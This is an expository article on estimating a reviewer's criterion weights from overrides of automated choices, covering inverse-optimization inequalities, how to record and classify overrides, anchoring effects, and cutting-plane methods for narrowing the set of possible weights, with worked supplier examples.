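# Inferring a reviewer's preference weights from overrides of automated choices

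## What an override reveals about a reviewer's weights

Many automated systems choose among options by computing a weighted sum of each option's scores on several criteria. A purchasing department can rank suppliers this way, and a navigation service can rank routes. A person who reviews the system's choices will sometimes override one by picking a different option. Each override is evidence about how the reviewer weighs the criteria, and a record of many overrides can yield an estimate of the reviewer's weights. Estimating them is a problem in inverse optimization, a branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed decisions.

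In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026), Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues use the example of a doctor in training who watches a senior physician choose treatments. The physician weighs effectiveness against side effects and speed of recovery against cost, but seldom explains how. The trainee sees only the treatment chosen, one patient at a time. Route planning has the same structure, and it motivates *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021). A map service proposes a route, the driver takes a different one, and the service learns which route the driver took.

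People may not be able to state their weights reliably, though asking a reviewer for them would be simpler than inferring them. *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (Gajos and Weld, 2005) describes Arnauld, a tool that learns weights for software that lays out user interfaces automatically. In a pilot study, two developers set all the weights by hand and then stated preferences between concrete layouts. Their answers contradicted their own weights 26% and 22% of the time. In a further 12% and 9% of cases, either the answer or the weights favoured one layout while the other treated the two layouts as equal. The sample is very small, but the disagreement is large, even though both developers had worked on the layout software.

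### The weighted sum

Suppose there are d criteria. Each option then has a criteria vector x = (x1, …, xd), the list of its scores, and each case comes with a menu of available options. A weight vector w = (w1, …, wd) gives the importance of each criterion, and the value of an option under w is the weighted sum

w·x = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd.

The reviewer's true weights, w*, are hidden. The system holds an estimate, ŵ, and recommends the option on the menu with the highest value under ŵ.

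Choices can reveal only the proportions between weights, because multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every option's value by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. To fix the scale, the weights here sum to 1. They are also non-negative, so a higher score on any criterion never counts against an option. This is reasonable as long as every criterion is defined so that higher scores are better, for instance by using "saving" instead of "cost". With three criteria, the permitted weight vectors form a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one criterion. A weight's meaning also depends on the scale of its scores. If saving is recorded on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, its weight relative to the others must fall by a factor of 100 to express the same preference.

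Theoretical work often lets the weight vector lie anywhere in a ball of radius 1 instead, including negative entries, as in the papers by Gupta and colleagues and by Gollapudi and colleagues. The geometry below is the same under either convention, but numerical results need rescaling before they can be compared.

The weighted sum assumes that an extra 0.1 of quality is worth the same to the reviewer whether the option is poor or excellent, and whatever its other scores are. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, describe two alternatives that market researchers use. In the ideal-point model, preference falls with the weighted squared distance from an ideal option, so an option can score too high on a criterion. In the part-worth model, each level of a criterion has its own value, and the steps between levels need not be equal. The part-worth model can be written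 as a weighted sum by treating each level as a separate yes-or-no criterion, but this increases the number of weights. A credit-card study that Green and colleagues describe had 12 attributes with 35 levels in total.

### From an override to an inequality

For example, a purchasing system might score suppliers on quality, saving and speed. The reviewer's true weights for these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The system doesn't have these weights. It starts with a weight of one third for each criterion and recommends supplier A, but the reviewer chooses supplier B.

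| Option | Quality | Saving | Speed | Value under equal weights | Value under true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommended) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.55 |
| B (reviewer's choice) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.533 | 0.59 |

The recommendation scored 0.55 under the reviewer's weights, and the replacement scored 0.59. The difference, 0.04, is the shortfall, and the sum of the shortfalls over all cases is the regret.

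Write δ for the reviewer's choice minus the recommendation, criterion by criterion. Here δ = (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1): in moving from A to B the reviewer gave up 0.4 of quality and 0.1 of speed to gain 0.3 of saving. If the reviewer judged correctly, B is worth at least as much as A under the true weights, so w*·δ ≥ 0. The system does not know w*, but it now knows that w* is among the weight vectors satisfying

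−0.4w1 + 0.3w2 − 0.1w3 ≥ 0.

This is a half-space constraint. Its boundary, where the left side equals zero, is a plane that separates the possible weight vectors that favour B from those that favour A. The derivation assumes only that B is at least as good as A by the reviewer's own standard. B need not be the best supplier on the menu, as Gupta and colleagues note for the general case.

A correct override rules out the system's current weights, ŵ, unless A and B had the same value under them. This holds for any menu and any number of criteria. The system recommended A because A had the highest value on the menu under ŵ, and B was also on the menu, so ŵ·δ ≤ 0. A correct override of A in favor of B implies w*·δ ≥ 0. Equal weights, for example, give (−0.4 + 0.3 − 0.1)/3 ≈ −0.067, which violates this constraint. In a tie, ŵ lies exactly on the boundary and is not ruled out. Other kinds of feedback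 don't offer the same guarantee, since an acceptance never rules out the current weights and a bare rejection doesn't show which option the reviewer would have preferred.

Because the weights sum to 1, w3 can be replaced by 1 − w1 − w2, and the constraint becomes

w2 ≥ 0.25 + 0.75w1.

Saving must therefore carry at least a quarter of the weight, and more if quality matters too. The override removes about 68% of the triangle of possible weights. The remaining region contains the true weights, but also (0, 0.3, 0.7), the weights of someone who cares mostly about speed. Such a reviewer would also have chosen B, the slower supplier, because B is only slightly slower and saves a good deal more. The override therefore doesn't show that this reviewer cares more about saving than about anything else.

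The record also leaves out the size of the shortfall, 0.04. It shows only that the reviewer preferred B. This override alone implies only that the shortfall is between 0 and 0.3, with 0.3 being the shortfall if saving carries all the weight. The inequality is the same whether the reviewer finds B marginally better or finds A unacceptable.

### Accurate weights and acceptable recommendations

A department might use a record of overrides to estimate the reviewer's weights accurately, perhaps because it wants to publish them, compare reviewers or apply them to a new kind of purchase. It might also use the record to build a system whose recommendations the reviewer would accept. The weight error ε, the distance between ŵ and w* after scaling both to a common length, measures performance on the first goal, and the shortfall measures performance on the second.

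Accurate weights are enough for good recommendations. Scale both weight vectors to length 1. Since ŵ·δ is never positive, subtracting it from w*·δ cannot make the result smaller, and so

w*·δ ≤ (w* − ŵ)·δ ≤ ε × (length of δ).

Gollapudi and colleagues use the first step to turn recommendation into a geometric search for w*. The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the running example, ε is about 0.36 and δ has length 0.51, so the shortfall is at most 0.18. On this scale, the actual shortfall is 0.065, which is the earlier 0.04 divided by the length of the true weight vector. As ε goes to zero, the shortfall must too.

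The converse fails, because a system can recommend well with inaccurate weights. A system with weights (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) would recommend B over A, as the reviewer does, so its shortfall on this menu is zero even though it gives saving nearly twice its true weight. But if one supplier is at (0.6, 0.6, 0.9) and another at (0.3, 0.7, 0.2), the system picks the second, by 0.655 to 0.615, while the reviewer would prefer the first, by 0.69 to 0.47. How well a system recommends therefore depends on the menus it is given, and a change in the menus can expose an error in the weights that had caused no shortfall before.

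How one judges a method depends on which goal comes first. Gajos and Weld scored their learned weights by the resulting layouts, ignoring the numerical values, because a continuum of values can produce the same layout. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, go further and argue that the effect on decisions should also determine how much to ask. Preferences among options that are unavailable, or already known to be worse than another option, do not need to be precise. In their experiments, asking mainly about the parameters relevant to the decision worked much better than reducing uncertainty evenly across all parameters.

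The gap between the goals is widest in the theory, where a guarantee of nearly perfect recommendations in the long run can come with no useful guarantee about the weights. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues keeps the regret below a fixed limit however many cases arrive. Yet their theorem guarantees only that the final estimate is within about 1.46 radii of w*, measured by the ball in which w* lies, and the starting estimate, at the ball's centre, was already within one radius.

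### Overrides and comparison queries

Reviewers override choices during their ordinary work. The system can also use comparison queries, which show the reviewer two options and ask which is better. Arnauld uses both methods. When a user right-clicks on part of an interface and picks a different control for it, the tool records the change as a preference. At other times, it asks the user to choose between two alternatives.

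An answer to a comparison query gives the same kind of inequality as an override, with δ now the preferred option minus the other. An override takes no reviewer time beyond the review itself, but the system cannot choose which menus come up, and a hundred similar cases may produce a hundred nearly identical constraints. Boutilier and colleagues note that methods based on observed behaviour often need considerable data before they support strong conclusions. A query takes extra time from the reviewer, but the system can choose a pair, even a hypothetical one, whose boundary runs through the middle of the remaining weights. The answer may also agree with ŵ, in which case it rules out other candidates and leaves the current estimate in place.

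Overrides are also subject to a selection effect, because they occur only when the reviewer prefers a different option from the one the current weights rank highest. As the recommendations improve, overrides become rarer. That is a success if the goal is acceptable recommendations, but it also leaves less evidence for estimating the weights, and this may happen well before the estimate is accurate. Querying the reviewer is a way to keep learning.

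### Origins

Early work on inverse optimization dealt with road networks. Planners assign a cost to each road and assume that drivers take the lowest-cost route, but drivers often weigh costs differently. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, looked for the smallest change to the planners' costs that would make the routes drivers actually use the lowest-cost ones. Each alternative route gives a linear inequality, and the costs that satisfy them all form an intersection of half-spaces. Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*, stated the version closest to overrides, which starts with weights on several objectives and a proposed solution and finds the smallest change in the weights that makes the solution optimal. Their general treatment, *Inverse Optimization* (2001), showed that when the original problem is a linear program,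 the inverse problem is one too, whether one minimizes the total change or the largest single change. Applied to the override of A by B, with Burton and Toint's least-squares measure of change, the method moves equal weights to about (0.24, 0.43, 0.32). These are closer to the reviewer's true weights, but they make A and B tie exactly. The smallest change that accounts for a choice revises the old weights cautiously, and there is no particular reason for it to give the best estimate of the reviewer's weights.

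Market researchers had worked on the same problem earlier, using designed questions. In conjoint analysis, which grew out of work in mathematical psychology in the 1960s, respondents judge invented product profiles and the analyst infers how much they value each attribute. The credit-card study allowed 186,624 possible cards; the researchers selected 64, and each respondent judged eight. By 2001, conjoint analysis had been applied thousands of times, according to Green and colleagues. *Estimating the Weights for Multiple Attributes in a Composite Criterion* (Srinivasan and Shocker, 1973) is even closer to the reviewer's case, because it uses linear programming to estimate one expert's weights from pairwise judgments. Research on preference elicitation in artificial intelligence, including work by Boutilier and colleagues and by Gajos and Weld, later applied the same inequalities to software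 that has to act for a user while the user's preferences are still uncertain.

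## Recording overrides and deciding what each one means

An override gives the inequality w·δ ≥ 0 only if the reviewer picked the replacement because it was better on the criteria. Reviewers also override because a rule forbids the recommended option, because they know something the scores leave out, or because they have no time to act on the recommendation. They accept recommendations for mixed reasons too. Whether an analyst can tell these cases apart later depends on what the system stored at the time.

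### What to record

For each case, a usable record includes the full menu of options, each option's criteria vector as the reviewer saw it, the recommendation, the final choice, the reviewer's identity and any reason the reviewer gave. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for clinicians who review recommendations from a medical AI system. That record adds the patient's later outcome but omits the menu, so it doesn't show which options the clinician passed over.

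The menu of options also affects how reliable a choice looks. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who likes route 1 best, then route 2, then route 3, but mixes up the top two 10% of the time. If a map service shows her all three, she takes route 1 in 90% of cases. If it shows her only routes 1 and 3, she always takes route 1. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but a log of the routes she took would make her seem surer of them when she was shown only two.

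Scores recalculated later can differ from those the reviewer saw. This happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, where a tool shows call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault that made some database queries return zeros, so some of the displayed scores were wrong. Other inputs changed for ordinary reasons, such as an update to who was listed as the perpetrator.

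The final choice recorded should be what the reviewer did, which can differ from what they clicked. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert that suggested drugs and tests for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors who accepted a suggestion still had to sign the resulting order, and they signed only about a third of these orders. A log of clicks would have counted the unsigned orders as acceptances.

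### What a single response implies

Suppose the purchasing menu from the earlier example has a third supplier, C, which scores 0.3 on quality, 0.6 on saving and 0.8 on speed. With equal weights, C scores 0.567 overall and A scores 0.600, so the system still recommends A. The table shows how much of the triangle of possible weights remains under different interpretations of the reviewer's response.

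| Response | Reading | Condition on the weights | Share of weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses B | B is at least as good as A | One inequality | 32% |
| Chooses B | B is the best on the menu | Two inequalities, B over A and B over C | 20% |
| Rejects A, names no replacement | Something else is better than A | B over A, or C over A | 57% |
| Accepts A | A is the best on the menu | Two inequalities, A over B and A over C | 43% |

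Reading the replacement as the best option gives one inequality per rejected option, so a menu of 20 yields 19 inequalities instead of one. This reading requires a stronger assumption, which fails in this example. Under the reviewer's true weights, C is worth 0.60 and B 0.59, but a reviewer who stops looking after finding something better than A may well choose B. The "best on the menu" reading then limits the weight on speed to at most 0.286. The true weight is 0.3, so this constraint excludes the true weights. Later overrides cannot restore them, because each new constraint only removes more weights. The stronger reading is reasonable when the menu is short and the reviewer compares all the options side by side. Otherwise the single inequality is safer.

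A rejection with no replacement is harder to use. It is consistent with any weights that favour B or C over A, and the region of such weights need not be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in it can pass outside. Here, weights of (0.4, 0.6, 0) favour B over A and weights of (0.3, 0, 0.7) favour C over A, but at their midpoint, (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), A is the best of the three. Many methods for narrowing down the weights need a convex region, so a system should ask for the replacement whenever it can.

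Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, use bare rejections by working with probabilities instead of strict inequalities. Their participants assembled pizzas with a robot and pressed buttons to approve or disapprove of what it did. If the weighted sum gives each option's value, their formula for the probability of rejecting A is

P(reject A) = (sum of e^(β w·x) over the other options) / (sum of e^(β w·x) over the whole menu),

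where a larger β means that the person more reliably favours options of higher value. For an approval, the numerator contains only A's term. The formula also shows how weak a bare rejection can be. If ten options have nearly equal values, it gives a 90% chance of rejection for any one of them, so observing a rejection is hardly informative.

Reviewers may also edit the recommended option. Singh and colleagues consider this the most informative response because the edit shows what the clinician prefers, suggests that the recommendation was nearly right and gives a direction of improvement. But that direction is not an estimate of the weights. Moving from A to B changes the scores by (−0.4, 0.3, −0.1), and reading those changes as weights would imply that the reviewer dislikes quality. An edit can also create an option that was not on the menu. If the current weights already rank that option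 above the recommendation, the override does not rule them out.

An acceptance is the least reliable response. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, so her agreement reveals almost nothing. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports an experiment in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. A person may accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. Unless there is evidence that the reviewer considered the alternatives, it is safer not to infer any constraint on the weights from an acceptance.

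### Why the reviewer overrode

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types. Their main example is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that guidelines recommend for heart failure but some clinicians have never prescribed on their own.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the recommendation | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something the system does not | The patient mentions not taking a prescribed medicine | The information the system uses |
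| Judgment | Has the same information but disagrees | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is high | The weights |
| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing |
| Protocol | Must follow an institutional rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The rules the system works under |
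| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out | A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Only judgment overrides should update the weights at full strength. A context override may point to a criterion missing from the model. Singh and colleagues discard workflow overrides and let capability overrides influence the weights only a little. A protocol override can still be somewhat useful. If a rule excluded supplier A, choosing B shows nothing about how the reviewer compares B with A, but it may show a preference for B over C. The analyst can remove A from the options and interpret the choice among the rest.

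The system usually has to infer the type of an override. Singh and colleagues suggest using the stated reason, the kind of replacement, the clinician's past overrides and how skilled colleagues responded to the same recommendation. They would assign each override a probability for each type. A system with a single reviewer has no colleagues' responses to compare, so it depends more on stated reasons.

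Their model of choice gives each clinician a capability, κ, between 0 and 1, for each area of medicine. It allows the value of an action to depend on the patient and on how the organisation is paid. With a weighted sum as the value, the probability that a clinician prefers the replacement is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(κ) w*·δ)), with β(κ) = β0 + β1κ.

Choices by more capable clinicians are less noisy. For suppliers A and B, w*·δ is 0.04. If β0 were 10 and β1 were 50, a reviewer with κ = 1 would prefer B 92% of the time, and one with κ = 0.2 would prefer it 69%. To fit the model, Singh and colleagues alternate between two steps. They hold the values fixed and estimate each clinician's capability from how well those values predict the clinician's choices, then hold the capabilities fixed and re-estimate the values, multiplying each response's contribution by β(κ).

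The purpose is to avoid what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose that 35 of 50 clinicians override the SGLT2 inhibitor recommendation and refer the patient to a cardiologist because they are unsure how to start the drug. A system that counts every response equally ranks referral above the drug and stops recommending it. Clinicians can then no longer accept the recommendation, so the system may never correct this mistake. Singh and colleagues therefore want systems to present low-ranked recommendations from time to time.

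The danger is real, but the proposed correction may not be enough. To outweigh 35 unskilled responses, each of the 15 skilled ones must count more than 2.3 times as much as each unskilled one. If the two groups have κ = 0.2 and κ = 1, β1 must be more than 2.5 times β0, which the framework does not guarantee. The noise formula also gives the better option at least even odds at any level of skill, so it cannot explain why most clinicians would avoid a better drug. That avoidance is a systematic bias, which a noise term does not represent. The capability estimates can also be wrong. If the model's initial predictions match the majority's choices, they will fit the 35 clinicians well, and the model will identify them as the skilled ones. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the fitted values against patient outcomes, which requires careful causal analysis. The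 35-of-50 case is hypothetical, and the paper does not validate the framework, though they say validation is under way.

Capability overrides are misleading evidence about w*. However, a department that mainly wants recommendations its reviewer will accept has some reason to learn from them, since the reviewer will probably reject the same option next time.

### How often people override, and when

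The highest override rates come from medication alerts, which warn a doctor about a prescription the doctor is entering. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Depending on the study, experts judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Overriding an alert usually means keeping one's own earlier choice, so these rates are a poor guide to how often people would replace an option the system chose from a menu. Rates for AI-based decision support look lower, at 12% to 38%, but only four of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reported them.

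A high override rate does not necessarily mean strong disagreement. Doctors in the trial that Samal and colleagues analysed overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%. In 650 of the 742 overrides, or 88%, the doctor gave the reason as a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Doctors said they would order a different dose in only 11 responses. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, which was often too early to decide on treatment. A system that treated every override as a judgment against the drug would have misread most of them. Frequent false alarms can distort the record further by making overriding a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes.

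The child-welfare study gives better evidence that people override selectively. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with this label, but only 57% of those that had it because of the fault. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting overstated risk, except among the highest scores.

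These workers could hear the call and consult the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Their overrides seem to have corrected wrong information, which makes them context overrides. Using them to re-estimate the weights would have changed the weights to compensate for a database fault. This is another reason to store the displayed scores alongside any later corrections.

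Agreement rates are just as hard to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, followed them 70% of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a randomized trial of the same tool, providing it had little overall effect on judges' decisions. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show how often the tool changed a decision.

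### The pull of the recommendation

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information received, such as a system's recommendation. A simple model of it adds a bonus b to the reviewer's weighted sum for the recommended option. The reviewer then overrides only if w*·δ ≥ b. When b is positive, an override still implies the usual constraint w*·δ ≥ 0 and is even stronger evidence than it appears. An acceptance shows only that no other option is better by more than b. With b = 0.06, the reviewer in the example would accept A even though both B and C are better.

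A negative b is worse for the constraints, because the reviewer may replace the recommendation with something slightly worse. Distrust of the system or a wish to look independent could cause this. Participants in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) answered a question, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. When the recommendation differed from their answer, the control group switched to it 79% of the time. The rate was 6.9 percentage points lower among participants whom the experimenters had made more concerned about their image.

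In experiments with medical images, reviewers' judgements shift strongly towards the automated recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. The prediction influenced the second estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. In about 7% of the assisted assessments, wrong advice led the expert to reverse an initially correct judgement about whether the sample had enough tumour cells for a DNA test. Yet accuracy improved overall, so some of the movement towards the AI was sensible use of information.

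Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary practice.

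Lee and colleagues found much less influence in a field experiment at a selective US university. They trained two similarly accurate models to score 19,545 applications and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The models disagreed on 73.2% of applicants. For these, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Since the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, a moderate relative effect remains possible. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the score was never meant to settle a decision. The experiment compared one score with another, so it cannot show how officers would have decided without a score.

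The pull therefore seems to vary with the task, and a department should measure it with its own reviewers instead of using a figure from medicine or admissions.

### Reason codes and blind choices

A short list of reasons that the reviewer can select with one click helps separate the five types. For the purchasing reviewer, the choices might be "I know something that isn't shown", "I weigh these criteria differently", "not practical now", "a rule prevents it" and "I'm not confident using this supplier". Singh and colleagues warn that even ten seconds of extra input per recommendation is too much for a busy clinician.

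Requiring a reason does not guarantee a useful one. The alert that Samal and colleagues studied required a reason for every override, and one doctor typed "x". Doctors could also defer the alert without giving a reason, and some did so repeatedly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of more than 4.4 million alerts, with no reason recorded for 37.7%. An explicit "no reason given" option is better than a false reason, because the analyst can then treat the override's type as unknown.

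Reason codes also don't explain acceptances. To study those, the system can hide its recommendation in a random sample of cases until the reviewer has chosen. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends asking clinicians for their judgement before they see the AI's, or using a second reader who never sees it. The trial that Samal and colleagues analysed allowed a similar comparison because the system generated alerts for a control group of doctors without displaying them. The control group ordered what the alert would have suggested in 34.6% of cases, compared with 49.9% in the group that saw it, so much of the agreement would have happened without the alert.

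Suppose a purchasing reviewer decides 200 sampled cases without seeing the recommendation and differs from it in 20% of them, but overrides 8% of the recommendations they do see. The 12-percentage-point difference estimates the net effect of seeing the recommendation, and the standard error of the 20% figure is about 3 points. The sample must be random, because hiding the recommendation only in easy cases would understate the effect.

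Blind choices are also good evidence about the weights. A reviewer who picks the recommended option without knowing that the system favours it has endorsed it independently, and one who has to choose from the whole menu is more likely to have compared all the options. The system can reveal its recommendation afterwards and allow a change, so the reviewer still benefits from its advice. The record should keep both choices. The blind one is better for estimating the weights, while a change of mind may mean that the reviewer was swayed by the recommendation or noticed something they had missed.

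## Computing the weights that remain possible

Each usable override adds one inequality. The version space is the set of weight vectors that satisfy all the inequalities so far, have no negative entries and sum to 1. If the reviewer has judged correctly every time, it contains w*. Because the inequalities are linear, the version space is a polytope, a bounded convex region with flat sides. With three criteria, it is a polygon that one can draw inside the weight triangle. With ten criteria, it is nine-dimensional and may have too many corners to list, so the analyst has to work directly from the inequalities.

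### Testing and measuring the region

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with thousands of constraints. Write δj for the reviewer's choice minus the recommendation in the jth override. This program tests whether any weights remain:

maximise t, subject to w·δj ≥ t for every override j, w1 + … + wd = 1, and every wi ≥ 0.

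If the largest t is positive, some weight vector satisfies every override by a positive margin. If it is negative, the version space is empty, often because the reviewer made a mistake or changed their mind.

Two more programs per criterion minimise and maximise wi over the version space, which gives the range of values each weight can still take. A similar program checks whether a new override adds anything by minimising w·δ over the existing version space. If the minimum is zero or more, every remaining weight vector was consistent with the reviewer's choice before the override arrived. This cannot happen if the system made its recommendation with weights from the interior of the version space, because a correct override either excludes those weights or sets a boundary that passes through them.

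### A second override

The first override in the purchasing example, B over A, left 9/28 of the weight triangle, or about 32%. The remaining region is also a triangle, with corners at (0, 0.25, 0.75), (0, 1, 0) and (0.43, 0.57, 0). Suppose the system's next estimate is the centroid of this region, which is the average of all the weight vectors in it. The centroid of a triangle is the average of its corners, so the new estimate is (0.143, 0.607, 0.250).

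The next case has a menu of two new suppliers, C = (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) and D = (0.5, 0.5, 0.7). (This C is not the supplier C that appeared on the extended first menu.) Under the centroid's weights, C is worth 0.561 and D 0.550, so the system recommends C. The reviewer takes D, which is worth 0.56 under the true weights, against 0.53 for C. Here δ = (−0.1, −0.2, 0.5), and the new constraint is

−0.1w1 − 0.2w2 + 0.5w3 ≥ 0, or equivalently 0.6w1 + 0.7w2 ≤ 0.5.

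The first override sets a minimum for the weight on saving, and the second sets a maximum. Together they leave about 13% of the original triangle.

| | Before any override | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the triangle left | 100% | 32% | 13% |
| Weight on quality | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.43 | 0 to 0.29 |
| Weight on saving | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.71 |
| Weight on speed | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.75 |
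| Centroid | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.143, 0.607, 0.250) | (0.096, 0.477, 0.427) |

The three ranges describe a box around the version space, and the box includes some weights that the overrides have excluded. For example, (0.25, 0.30, 0.45) is within every range in the last column but ranks A above B.

### Choosing the next estimate

Every point in the version space fits the record equally well, so the analyst needs another reason to choose one. An estimate near the middle is better than one near the edge because the next override will remove a substantial part of the space, whichever direction it comes from. With an estimate near the edge, the override may remove only a sliver. Boyd's *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods* compares four definitions of the middle.

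| Centre | Definition | After the first override | Computation | Most that can remain after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | Average of all points in the region | (0.143, 0.607, 0.250) | Very hard exactly; sampling approximates it | 63% of the volume |
| Ellipsoid centre | Centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside | (0.143, 0.607, 0.250) | A convex optimization problem | A share 1 − 1/n of the volume, in n dimensions |
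| Analytic centre | Point with the largest product of slacks | (0.137, 0.656, 0.207) | Newton's method | No fixed share |
| Chebyshev centre | Centre of the largest ball that fits inside | (0.176, 0.649, 0.176) | One linear program | No fixed share |

The centroid has the best guarantee but takes the most computation. Rademacher proved in *Approximating the Centroid is Hard* that computing it exactly is #P-hard for a polytope defined by inequalities, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult combinatorial puzzle, and no fast method is known. In practice, one can approximate the centroid by averaging random points from the region. Boyd notes that the centroid method can be adapted to work with such an approximation.

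The centroid is also the average of w if every remaining weight vector is equally likely. This assumption favours some preferences over others, depending on the scales of measurement. If the department recorded saving on a scale of 0 to 100 and rescaled the weights to sum to 1 again, the same assumption would favour different preferences and produce a different centroid.

The ellipsoid centre coincides with the centroid in a triangle, but not in general. Its guarantee weakens as criteria are added. With ten criteria, n is 9 and a cut might leave 89% of the volume. Boyd nevertheless considers it a good practical method when each new cut is hard to obtain. That is the case here, since a reviewer's attention is much scarcer than computer time.

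The Chebyshev centre requires the least computation, but it is sensitive to scaling because stretching the region along one axis changes which ball is the largest that fits.

The analytic centre is the weight vector that minimises the logarithmic barrier

Φ(w) = −(log w1 + … + log wd) − (log w·δ1 + … + log w·δk)

among weights that sum to 1, where k is the number of overrides. Each w·δj is the slack in one override, the amount by which w favours the reviewer's choice. As a slack approaches zero, its term grows without limit, so the minimum stays away from every boundary. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, use this centre to learn how people weigh the goals of a transplant system. Their barrier also includes a tolerance for imprecise answers.

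Newton's method finds the analytic centre by repeatedly solving a small system of linear equations. In a test with 20 variables in *Analytic Center Cutting-Plane Method* (Boyd, Vandenberghe and Skaf, 2008), it took about ten steps per centre. The work per step grows with the number of constraints times the square of the number of variables. With 20 criteria and 200 constraints, each step takes roughly 80,000 arithmetic operations, which a laptop does almost instantly.

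Unlike the other centres, the analytic centre depends on the list of constraints as well as on the region. After the first override, the rule that saving's weight cannot be negative is redundant, because the override already requires at least 0.25, but the rule still adds a term to the barrier. Without that term, the analytic centre would equal the centroid. The term raises the weight on saving from 0.607 to 0.656. Repeated overrides have a much larger effect. Recording the override of A by B ten times would leave the version space unchanged but move the analytic centre to about (0.035, 0.906, 0.059). Ten similar purchases would then look like strong evidence that the reviewer cares almost only about saving.

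An analyst who uses the analytic centre should therefore first remove duplicates and other redundant constraints. Boyd and colleagues rank constraints by relevance and suggest keeping three to five times as many as there are variables. In their 20-variable test, keeping only 60 constraints had almost no effect on progress, even though the full list grew to 240. But a fixed limit can discard a constraint that still matters, which lets excluded weights back in. Removing only the constraints that the linear program identifies as redundant avoids this.

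All these computations are easier with few criteria. Karimi, Moazeni and Tunçel (2018), in *A Utility Theory Based Interactive Approach to Robustness in Linear Optimization*, also use cutting planes and analytic centres to search for a decision maker's weights. They recommend working with between 1 and 20 factors that matter to that person, which simplifies the questions and the computation.

### How fast the volume shrinks

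The 63% in the table comes from a theorem that Grünbaum proved in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes* (1960). If a hyperplane through the centroid cuts an n-dimensional convex body in two, each piece has at least (n/(n+1))^n of the volume.

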